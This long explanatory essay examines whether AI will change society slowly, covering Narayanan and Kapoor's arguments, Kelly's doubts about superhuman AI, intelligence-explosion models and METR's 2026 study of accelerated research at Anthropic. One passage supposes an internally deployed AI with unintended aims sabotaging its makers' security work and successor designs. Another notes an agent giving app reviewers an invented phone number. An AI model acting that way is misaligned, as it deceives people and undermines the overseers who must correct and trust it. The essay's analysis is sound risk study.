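A tool can reach a billion people before it changes how hospitals or courts work, because giving people access is much quicker than changing what they do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor sum this up as "deployment is not diffusion". For example, almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

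GPT-5 then started choosing the thinking model automatically when a question seemed to need it, and use of that model rose sharply. The guide presents this as an example of the hard work of building products. The change also shows that a developer can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption with a single update, without waiting for people to change their habits.

Hospitals face barriers to using AI that software updates won't remove. A doctor who relies on AI for a diagnosis remains liable for malpractice, and regulators have to approve medical devices. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Even transcription has been difficult, because the software sometimes invents things nobody said, as the Mozilla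 Foundation notes. The survey figures predate the strongest current models, so they are better evidence of how adoption began than of where it is now.

The best-known forecast that confused AI's ability with its impact was about radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades. This expectation does not appear to rest on any identified ability in which radiologists beat AI. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, in which case AI could match a radiologist at every listed task and still be unable to replace one.

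When lawyers work faster, they can create more work for opposing lawyers and judges. If AI let lawyers on both sides write a brief in a tenth of the time, each side might use the time it saved to file more motions. With the same number of judges, the court could then take longer to decide cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition in legal services and scientific research often turns gains from AI into arms races of this kind.

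In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also try to explain why so many people feel that AI is spreading at unprecedented speed. They first dismissed the feeling as a cognitive bias but now think there is a real reason for it. In the 1990s, people waited for computers to become affordable, and many tried the internet at work or at a friend's house before paying for it at home, so they had years of practice before they used it heavily. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor still believe that instant deployment has made diffusion only slightly faster.

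### Evidence from software and company earnings

Software should be among the easiest parts of the economy for AI to change, since programmers have adopted AI very quickly and face few regulatory barriers. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter in June 2026, divides software engineering and other knowledge work into three layers: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result. Delivery includes checking the code, fitting it into a customer's systems, maintaining it and taking responsibility when it fails. AI greatly shortens the middle layer, but the essay argues that better models alone will not do the same for the other two.

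Narayanan told Mounk that each layer is about a third of the work. A standard formula shows how much this matters:

output multiplier = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If p is one third, making the coding ten times faster raises total output by about 43%, and even instant coding raises it by only 50%. But the result depends heavily on p. If AI made all three layers ten times faster, output would rise tenfold. The formula also assumes the other layers stay the same size, whereas Narayanan says they have expanded to fill the time saved.

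*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, examines whether more capable coding tools lead to a corresponding increase in finished products. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it in support of their three layers (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). If both figures described the same developers, each release would now involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2). The 180% is the upper figure, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

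These results are what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they don't show that the gap will last. Some of the extra code may be waiting for review, and some may be experiments that developers would once have thought too much work to try. Downloads depend on how many programs people want as well as how many exist, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use. A 30% rise in releases would also be a large gain in most industries.

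Another study found that developers' pull requests rose to about twice the baseline. A pull request is a proposal to add code to a shared project, made after writing the code and before releasing it. The number of pull requests doesn't show whether anyone accepts them or how useful they are. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues point out that project maintainers would reject many AI solutions that pass a benchmark's automatic tests.

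McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of firms with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of all firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

Firms can only estimate what they would have earned without AI. The survey question also counts any effect, however small, so the 37% figure would have been the same even if every firm in that group had doubled its gains. And competition can pass the benefits of a technology to customers through lower prices, leaving profits flat even though the technology works. The flat share is consistent with an early stage of slow diffusion, but also with a technology that never does much for most firms.

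Employment figures are an even weaker measure of speed. Narayanan said in 2026 that the number of software engineers was still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. This is good evidence against the prediction that AI would make them obsolete once it could write the code. But he also said AI already writes most of the code, which means the daily work of a whole profession changed within a few years. In 2025, "AI as Normal Technology" had described AI's impact on real software engineering as apparently modest. Where regulation is light and a computer can check much of the work, adaptation has been faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest.

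### Ways around the speed limits

One reply to the historical argument is that AI runs on phones and computers people already own. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, therefore compares it to social media, search and smartphones, which spread in years. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a finding that generative AI, within two years of its first mass-market product, reached twice the share of American adults that the personal computer did within three. They argued that AI's spread might still be slower after accounting for hours of use and the high price of early computers. The critique is right that existing devices remove a major cause of delay. But smartphones spread quickly partly because each buyer could decide alone, whereas a hospital adopting AI has to agree on new procedures with its staff, insurers and regulators.

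AI might also integrate itself into companies by reading their documents, connecting their old databases and training their staff. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues have produced some of the best evidence for this. In 2026 they asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant signing the app, posting a privacy policy, filling in forms and getting through Apple's review. The agent succeeded, at a cost of about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and most of the rest went on checking the app's status. The agent's two errors were forgetting where the correct login details were and giving Apple's reviewers an invented phone number.

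This was a single run with a simple app, but it shows that an agent can handle some of the bureaucracy between a working program and a product. The invented phone number also shows why organisations hesitate. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a Faster, Please! comment on METR's results from May 2026, argues that a new record for autonomy will not by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

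Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and some obstacles have little to do with knowledge. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. A more intelligent adviser might not get the agencies and politicians involved to agree. But AI might need less practice in each workplace than Narayanan and Kapoor assume. Cotra asked what would happen if skills that AI learned from games, code and simulations transferred to messier work. Narayanan accepted that this would count strongly against the speed limits. A central question in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* is whether developers could build AGI without learning from the outside world.

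Competition is a third way to shorten the delay. If existing firms reorganise too slowly, new firms designed around AI from the start could take their customers, as Mounk suggested to Narayanan. The effect could be considerable in software, advertising or online retail, where a new firm can grow fast. It would be smaller in medicine, where a new hospital needs the same licences as an old one, and almost nil in criminal courts, because defendants cannot choose a faster court. The argument for decades of delay is therefore stronger for public institutions and regulated professions than for the economy as a whole. Even the critique describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "probably closer to right than wrong" on the question of whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

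The hardest cases for the argument involve dangers that do not depend on wide adoption. An AI company can use its own models for research and to guard its data centres long before it releases them to the public. Its engineers already know the technology, and it has no customers to persuade. If such a system had aims that its makers did not intend, it could sabotage their security work or the design of its successors. This would be consistent with the fourth premise, that harm comes mainly from deployment, because the company would have deployed the system internally. But the slow adaptation of hospitals and courts would not prevent such sabotage.

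Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it could not overcome them by improving its own design. But they write in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also agree that someone who wants to misuse AI does not have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt it. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of slow effects on jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan base their case for safety on separate arguments about defence and human control, and they accept that a reader can consistently believe their economic argument without believing those.

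## The argument that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning

AI could change society slowly and still end up much smarter than people. Kevin Kelly's objection is more basic, because he doubts that "smarter than people" means anything definite. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *Wired* subtitled *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, made five claims against the expectation that superhuman AI will soon take over. Four of them are about the nature of intelligence (the fifth is that thinking alone does not solve problems):

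1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.
2. Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either.
3. Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in another medium.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.

Kelly admitted that he could be wrong. He put the probability of a superhuman AI above zero and agreed that engineers should try to build friendly AI. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but should not govern city planning. This makes it hard to take literally his first claim, that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A meaningless statement has no probability, so anyone who calls superhuman AI unlikely must have some idea of what it would be. A more defensible claim is that "smarter" is too vague to support confident forecasts.

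### Many abilities and no single ranking

Kelly was attacking the kind of graph Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*, which places animals, people and future machines along one line. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because they are good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly has since written on his blog, The Technium, that intelligence is like a chemical compound whose elements nobody has yet identified.

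His premise can be made exact. Suppose that minds A and B each have a score on n abilities, written a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ. A dominates B if

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every ability i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one.

If mind A is at least as good as mind B at every ability and better at one or more, A has the higher total under any positive weights. If each mind is better than the other at one or more abilities, which has the higher total depends on the weights.

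Kelly's *Three Modes of Cognition* (The Technium, 2026) divides humanlike intelligence into knowledge reasoning, which comes from reading; world sense, a grasp of how physical things behave; and continuous learning from experience. The example below uses these three abilities, with invented scores.

| Ability | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge reasoning | 95 | 50 |
| World sense | 40 | 80 |
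| Continuous learning | 10 | 80 |

With equal weights, the person wins by 70 to about 48. If knowledge reasoning counts for 80% and the other two for 10% each, the model wins:

- Model: 0.8 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 81
- Person: 0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.1 × 80 = 56

The ranking reverses when the weight on knowledge reasoning passes 55%, if the other two abilities split the remaining weight equally. Changing the units of a test has the same effect as changing its weight. Dominance avoids both problems because it depends only on who is ahead on each ability.

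In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend Kelly's premise by arguing that any formula for overall intelligence is arbitrary, because another about as plausible would give a very different result. IQ tests do not solve this problem. Language models already score above the human average on them, but high scores may not go with broader abilities in machines, even if they do in people.

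This is a good argument against measuring intelligence with a single number, but the weights are not arbitrary for a particular purpose. Kelly himself writes that answering questions mostly takes book knowledge, driving mostly takes world sense, and many jobs require people to learn as they go. An employer can therefore judge a model better than a person at one job and worse at another without any general scale.

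*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on Princeton CITP's blog, replies to Kelly with the example of baseball. Playing centre field takes several skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is better at it than the post's author because they are far ahead of him in all of those skills. A machine that beat people at every mental ability would be smarter than them in the same clear sense.

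Kelly partly anticipated this in his essay. He accepted that AIs would exceed people in many dimensions but predicted that no single AI would do everything better, just as, after 200 years of industry, no single machine can outdo an average person at every physical task. That may be true, but it is a forecast about which machines people will build, and it could be false only if "better at everything" has a meaning.

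Dominance, which means being better in every domain, is also a much stricter standard than necessary. Humans don't dominate even squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where they buried their acorns. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows a few exceptions, and it requires only a comparison in each of a list of domains, not an overall scale of intelligence.

The list of domains is still vague. A machine that lacks physical skill could still qualify if physical skill is one domain out of fifty, but it might not if grasping, balance and finding the way through a cluttered room are separate domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no neutral way to draw up such a list. They also expect AI to remain a mixture of superhuman strengths and odd weaknesses. Their argument shows that Bostrom's definition has borderline cases, but a machine far ahead in science, strategy,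 persuasion and practical judgement would not be one of them.

### Which abilities would make AI dangerous

The case for catastrophe does not depend on the word "intelligence". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) replaced it with specific capacities one can compare between systems, such as the capacity to do science, create weapons or take over the world. An AI would need to surpass people only in the abilities that confer power. Squirrels remember acorns better than people do, but that ability does not give them control of the forests. If knowledge reasoning were enough to seize control of computer networks, the model's low score for world sense would not protect anyone.

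People who fear catastrophe still have to name the abilities that confer power and show that AI is likely to acquire them together. Chalmers acknowledged that this is not trivial. A measure of intelligence might correlate with the ability to calculate but much less with wisdom, and abilities that correlate in people might not correlate in machines. Kelly's first premise is therefore a sound objection to inferring from AI's success in mathematics that it could outwit a government.

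The same premise also makes it harder to infer from an AI's silly mistakes that it is safe. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre error shows only that a system has a blind spot, as an optical illusion does in people. They also discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that anyone who expects AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard, because it may never go through a humanlike stage.

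### Whether a general system can beat specialists

Kelly wrote in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015) that human thinking is "not general at all" and is only one of many possible species of thinking. In a 2017 essay, he added the engineering argument that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will be like a Swiss Army knife, passable at many tasks but never as good as a tool made for the job.

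This trade-off applies to designs with the same resources. A specialist that uses 10 units of computing power may lose to a general system that has 1,000 units and can use 50 of them on the same task. The argument also compares general AI with specialised machines, when the relevant comparison is with people. A human chess player uses the same brain to recognise faces and cook dinner, so breadth limits human performance too. A general AI could lose to a specialised machine in every field and still be far better than the best person in each, which would satisfy Bostrom's definition.

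AlphaZero was an early sign that general methods could do better than Kelly expected. According to the University of Notre Dame, it beat the specialist chess program Stockfish, winning 28 games and losing none, and the same learning method also produced the best Go player in the world. The method was general, but it produced specialists that could not do everyday tasks such as ordering food in a restaurant.

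Language models weakened Kelly's claim much more, because a single trained system does many kinds of work. Narayanan and Kapoor note, for example, that large language models have made it relatively trivial to develop a translation application. One system can do many kinds of work partly because skills carry over, so a model that has learned grammar from novels does not have to learn it again for contracts.

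Google's general-purpose Gemini is in the same leading group on the ForecastBench forecasting leaderboard as Foresight-v3, a model made for forecasting, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Lightning Rod makes Foresight-v3, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how well Gemini did. It also says that Foresight-v3 is the only model at that level that runs on a single graphics chip.

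Kelly's claim therefore holds mostly as a point about efficiency. A specialized system can do the same work with less computing power, and adapting a general model to one field can improve it further, as with OpenAI's Astra for Law. This matters to a company choosing what to buy, but it does not show that a general system has to remain less capable than specialized ones, let alone less capable than people.

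### Human thinking in another medium

Kelly's third premise is a reply to people who expect to run human minds on computers. They rely on the Church–Turing thesis, which Kelly describes as the idea that all computation is equivalent given unlimited memory and time. Real computers have limited memory and time, so a process that runs quickly in brain tissue might be too slow to be useful on a chip. Kelly concludes that very humanlike thinking requires something very like brain tissue. Growing that tissue would be expensive, and pregnancy already produces a human in nine months.

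Even if all this is right, superhuman AI does not have to think like a person. As Princeton CITP puts it, a superintelligence "only needs to outperform us". Chalmers lists copying a brain neuron by neuron as one of several routes to AI, along with machine learning and artificial evolution. He doubts that copying brains would be enough to surpass human intelligence, because making a copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent.

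Kelly's own comparison with flight supports this reply. Engineers took inspiration from birds but built fixed wings and propellers, which he calls "alien flying". An airliner cannot land on a twig, but it carries hundreds of people faster than any bird can fly. Kelly is probably right that AI will be similarly alien, but alien systems can be more powerful than the natural ones that inspired them.

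Kelly's point about time can also favour machines. If real-world speed matters as much as he says, a chip that performs some mental task a thousand times faster than a brain has an advantage at that task.

### How far above people the limits are

Kelly's fourth premise is that reason is probably finite, because temperature, space and speed all are. He then asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

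Kelly's own examples suggest why a limit need not be close. Nothing can go faster than light, but light is about 30 million times as fast as a human sprinter. Chess programs are far better than the best human players, so people are not at the limit of that narrow ability. Chalmers finds it implausible that the limit of intelligence, or of the ability to create it, is exactly the human level. Brains are also limited by the speed of biological processing, and machines are not. The physicist Max Tegmark told the *Guardian* that no law of physics prevents people from building machines more intelligent than themselves. This shows only that such machines are possible, but that possibility is what Kelly questions.

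Kelly also argued in 2017 that nobody had evidence of intelligence growing exponentially, meaning doubling at regular intervals. He said only the resources going into AI were growing that way. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, have since doubled fairly regularly, at least for software tasks. But whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. If task length doubles every few months, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and there is no natural reason to call one rather than the other "intelligence". Kelly was right that nobody can say whether intelligence is growing exponentially until somebody chooses a measure. A software company can still ask when AI will manage a month's work, and that question has a clear answer whether or not the ability is called intelligence.

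### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kelly that intelligence is not well defined on a single scale, but they accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and technology let them change the planet's climate. A person alone in a forest has hardly any of this power, because it comes from tools and from institutions such as universities, companies and governments.

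If tools count as part of human ability, AI counts too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who act with its help. They think people with AI can keep up with AI alone in most work. The main exceptions are tasks that depend on fast reactions or long, rapid calculations. In chess, for example, they concede that a person can hardly do better than follow a chess program's advice.

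One reason to expect people with AI to keep up with AI alone is that they can always accept its answer. They do worse only if they overrule it badly or slow it down, and they help only by knowing when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 cases right, and a person overrules it in 20 of them. If the AI was right in 14 of those 20 and the person is right in only 10, the team's total falls to 86.

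Evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim would therefore come from trials that compare an AI working alone with skilled people who use the same AI and are free to defer to it. They already concede that the AI does better alone in chess, so that result means little. If adding a person consistently lowered performance in medical diagnosis, business strategy and scientific research, that would be strong evidence against their claim.

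The claim that a team of humans and AI will keep up with AI alone could also be true but matter little. If a chief executive approves everything an AI recommends, the two together perform exactly as well as the AI alone, so the team has not fallen behind. But the AI is doing the thinking, and the chief executive's power depends on being able to refuse its recommendations.

The comparison also assumes that the AI does its honest best for the people using it, since otherwise they could not match that same AI. If the most capable system were misaligned, its opponents would have to rely on weaker systems, and the fact that people plus AI can match AI would offer little reassurance. The distinction between intelligence and power usefully draws attention to what an AI can do in the world, but it does not show that people will keep the larger share of that power.

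### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that can be used to test their view of human ability. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance in both, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. This improves on Kelly's suggestion that people might be at the limit, because Narayanan and Kapoor name particular abilities and give a reason.

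The Brier score shows how chance limits a forecaster. If an event has a true probability p and someone forecasts q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Some forecasting error is unavoidable. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.21, and someone who says 60% has one of 0.22. If the best people are usually that close, even a vastly more intelligent system could improve on them only slightly. But the true probability depends on the information available. An election that looks like a 70% chance to a newspaper reader may look much more certain to a system that has analysed every local poll, so some of the error that seems unavoidable may come from information people have not had time to read.

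The forecasting prediction has held so far, but it may not for long. Lightning Rod reports that the best AI systems on ForecastBench are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This tie could mean that AI has reached a ceiling at the human level, or that it is passing through that level as it improves. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* claims that AI already beats the best people. Some of its evidence is anecdotes about people whose systems made large profits on prediction markets and the stock market, and people whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it.

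Better evidence comes from a tournament on 30 crowdfunding projects, described in University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*. The projects began after the models' training data ended, so the data could not have included the results. The models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training ranked the projects by expected fundraising. The best models significantly outperformed the people, according to NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?*. But 30 projects is a small sample, and picking successful products is a different task from forecasting elections.

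The prediction about persuasion has held up less well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 462* that the study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and that the human experts could match the AI only when the researchers placed artificial constraints on it.

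Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that donations were a poor test, because people often give to charity willingly. Nobody in the study had to do anything dangerous or ruinous, so it doesn't refute their prediction about self-interest. But their reason for the prediction looks much weaker, because an AI could not have raised nearly three times as much as expert persuaders if the experts were already close to the limit. The conversations were in text, which may have put canvassers at a disadvantage if they usually work face to face, but much persuasion now happens in text. *AI is Not Normal Technology* expects both predictions to fail. The most informative next experiment on persuasion would give the human experts the same AI and test whether they do better than the AI alone.

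## The argument that AI cannot rapidly improve itself

Even if intelligence far above the human level is possible, AI could take a very long time to reach it. The best-known argument that progress would be fast comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who warned about advanced AI in the 1960s. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good thought the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

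Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, but not that an intelligence explosion would follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 1% better, which designs one that is 0.1% better, and so on. Each machine is better than the one before, yet none is more than about 11% better than the first. If each new design took thirty years, people would also have plenty of time to react.

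Sceptics argue that real improvements would shrink or slow down in this way because research needs experiments, intelligence depends on its surroundings, and good ideas get harder to find.

### Experiments and surroundings

Kelly's fifth claim in 2017 was that thinking alone does not solve problems. He called the opposite belief "thinkism". He argued that nobody can cure cancer or stop ageing just by thinking about what biologists already know, because someone has to run experiments on living things, which take time to grow, fall ill and recover.

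This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could end disease in a month. It is a weaker argument against self-improvement, because AI researchers run their experiments on computers. They still have to wait for results, since training a large model takes weeks or months and every company has a limited number of chips. A team with a thousand promising ideas may be able to test only fifty. A more intelligent researcher, human or AI, could pick a better fifty, or find small tests that predict how a large model will behave. Nobody knows how much faster research could become this way without more chips.

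In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that a brain is intelligent only as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He doubted, for example, that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. In his view, most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. No individual has designed a mind smarter than their own, and Chollet thought that only a whole civilisation could, over a long time.

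This argument counts against a machine that rewrites its own code in isolation. But AI systems that do research for a company can read the published literature, write and run programs, and work with human engineers, so they already have much of what Chollet thought an improving mind needs. The company can also run thousands of copies at once. If a civilisation can improve AI, adding many AI researchers to it should speed up the improvement, unless something else limits the pace.

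Chollet argued against rapid self-improvement in AI by comparing it to science. Science already improves itself, because better knowledge leads to better instruments, which lead to better knowledge. The resources going into science have grown exponentially, but he judged that progress has been roughly linear. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, later generations spend longer learning what is already known, and large fields are hard to coordinate. This is plausible, but the judgment that progress is roughly linear depends on how one measures the importance of a discovery, which has no natural unit.

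### When ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Companies maintained the pace only by hiring more researchers.

A simple equation from the economics of growth shows what this means for self-improving AI:

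growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the capability of AI, R is research effort, and c is a constant.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the growth. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and queue for the same computers.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces only half as much growth once A has become four times as large.

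While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can recruit. If AI does the research, R grows with A. Suppose the two grow in proportion. A can then replace R in the equation, with a different constant k:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

When λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate of A. When they are equal, A doubles at regular intervals. When β is larger, the growth rate falls, but A keeps rising. The table shows how long successive doublings take if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

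| Doubling of A | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 6th | 4 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| 11th | 6 weeks | 12 months | 8 years |

With β at 0.3, the equation predicts infinitely many doublings in a little over five years. No real system can become infinitely capable, so the equation must fail before then. It can describe how an explosion would start, but it can't predict how capable AI would be when the explosion ended.

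The chip figures give a rough idea of the two exponents in one industry. Transistor density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. For growth to stay steady, λ × 4.2 has to equal β × 21, so β was about a fifth of λ. Ideas got harder to find, but growth would still have sped up if better chips had themselves supplied research effort in proportion to their improvement.

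Bloom and his colleagues' estimate for the American economy as a whole supports the opposite conclusion, with β about three times λ. Neither result transfers directly to AI, because density and intelligence are different things, and nobody knows whether an AI that is twice as capable on some test does twice as much useful research. It is well established that ideas get harder to find, but to rule out an explosion, a sceptic also has to show that in AI research the difficulty rises faster than AI's own contribution.

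### The part of research that AI does not speed up

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, whereas AI may speed up some kinds of research work far more than others. The formula that limits the gains from faster coding applies here too. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the other 20% at their old speed, the whole goes about 3.6 times faster:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

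Even if AI did its 80% of the work instantly, the remaining 20% would take as long as before, so the whole process could go at most 5 times faster.

That limit applies only while AI's share stays at 80%. At 95% the maximum speedup is 20 times, and at 99% it is 100 times. A sceptic who relies on bottlenecks therefore needs a reason to think that a substantial part of research will stay slow. Experiments on scarce chips are more likely to stay slow than programming, which AI already does much faster than people.

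Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, nevertheless calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

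Suppose, he argues, that researchers once spent half their time on coding and that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding then took no time, their output could at most double, and they could use at most twice as much code. If they produce eight times as much code, either they have found ways to substitute code for other work or much of the code adds little. In a discussion of Kwa's note, one commenter suggests that developers may be testing more product ideas because it is easy, while finding good ones about as often as before.

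### METR's study at Anthropic

Better evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's list of what it could see, quoted by the blogger thezvi, includes test scores for unreleased models, figures for computing power, and staff surveys. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information as too sensitive.

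METR's main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

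The estimate depends on the choice of method as much as on the noise in the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. The early scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. The news site Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, so anyone who sees only public models would miss part of the change.

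METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If that figure is right, AI alone contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, raising the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

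People still ran the research, and METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this might soon change. Good's argument starts with a machine that surpasses every human designer, but Anthropic appears to have sped up with much weaker systems. AI therefore does not have to be superhuman to accelerate AI research.

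Staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. Those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because it came from quick Slack polls and because one person's productivity is different from the company's pace. Under the bottleneck formula, if staff were 12 times faster at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, the whole would go only about twice as fast. METR (2026) had already found in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research, partly because the sample was too small.

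### What Anthropic redacted

The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, though METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

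If AI does speed up research, this defence is reasonable, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR pointed out that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These disclosures make METR more credible, but readers can't check its judgement without the missing data.

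METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But its understanding of those limits changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its assessment. Of METR's findings, this one bears most directly on Kelly's objection about experiments, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis behind it.

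In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic wrote in its public report in August that AI had clearly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, so Anthropic's wording sounded more reassuring than the evidence allowed.

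### Other explanations for the acceleration

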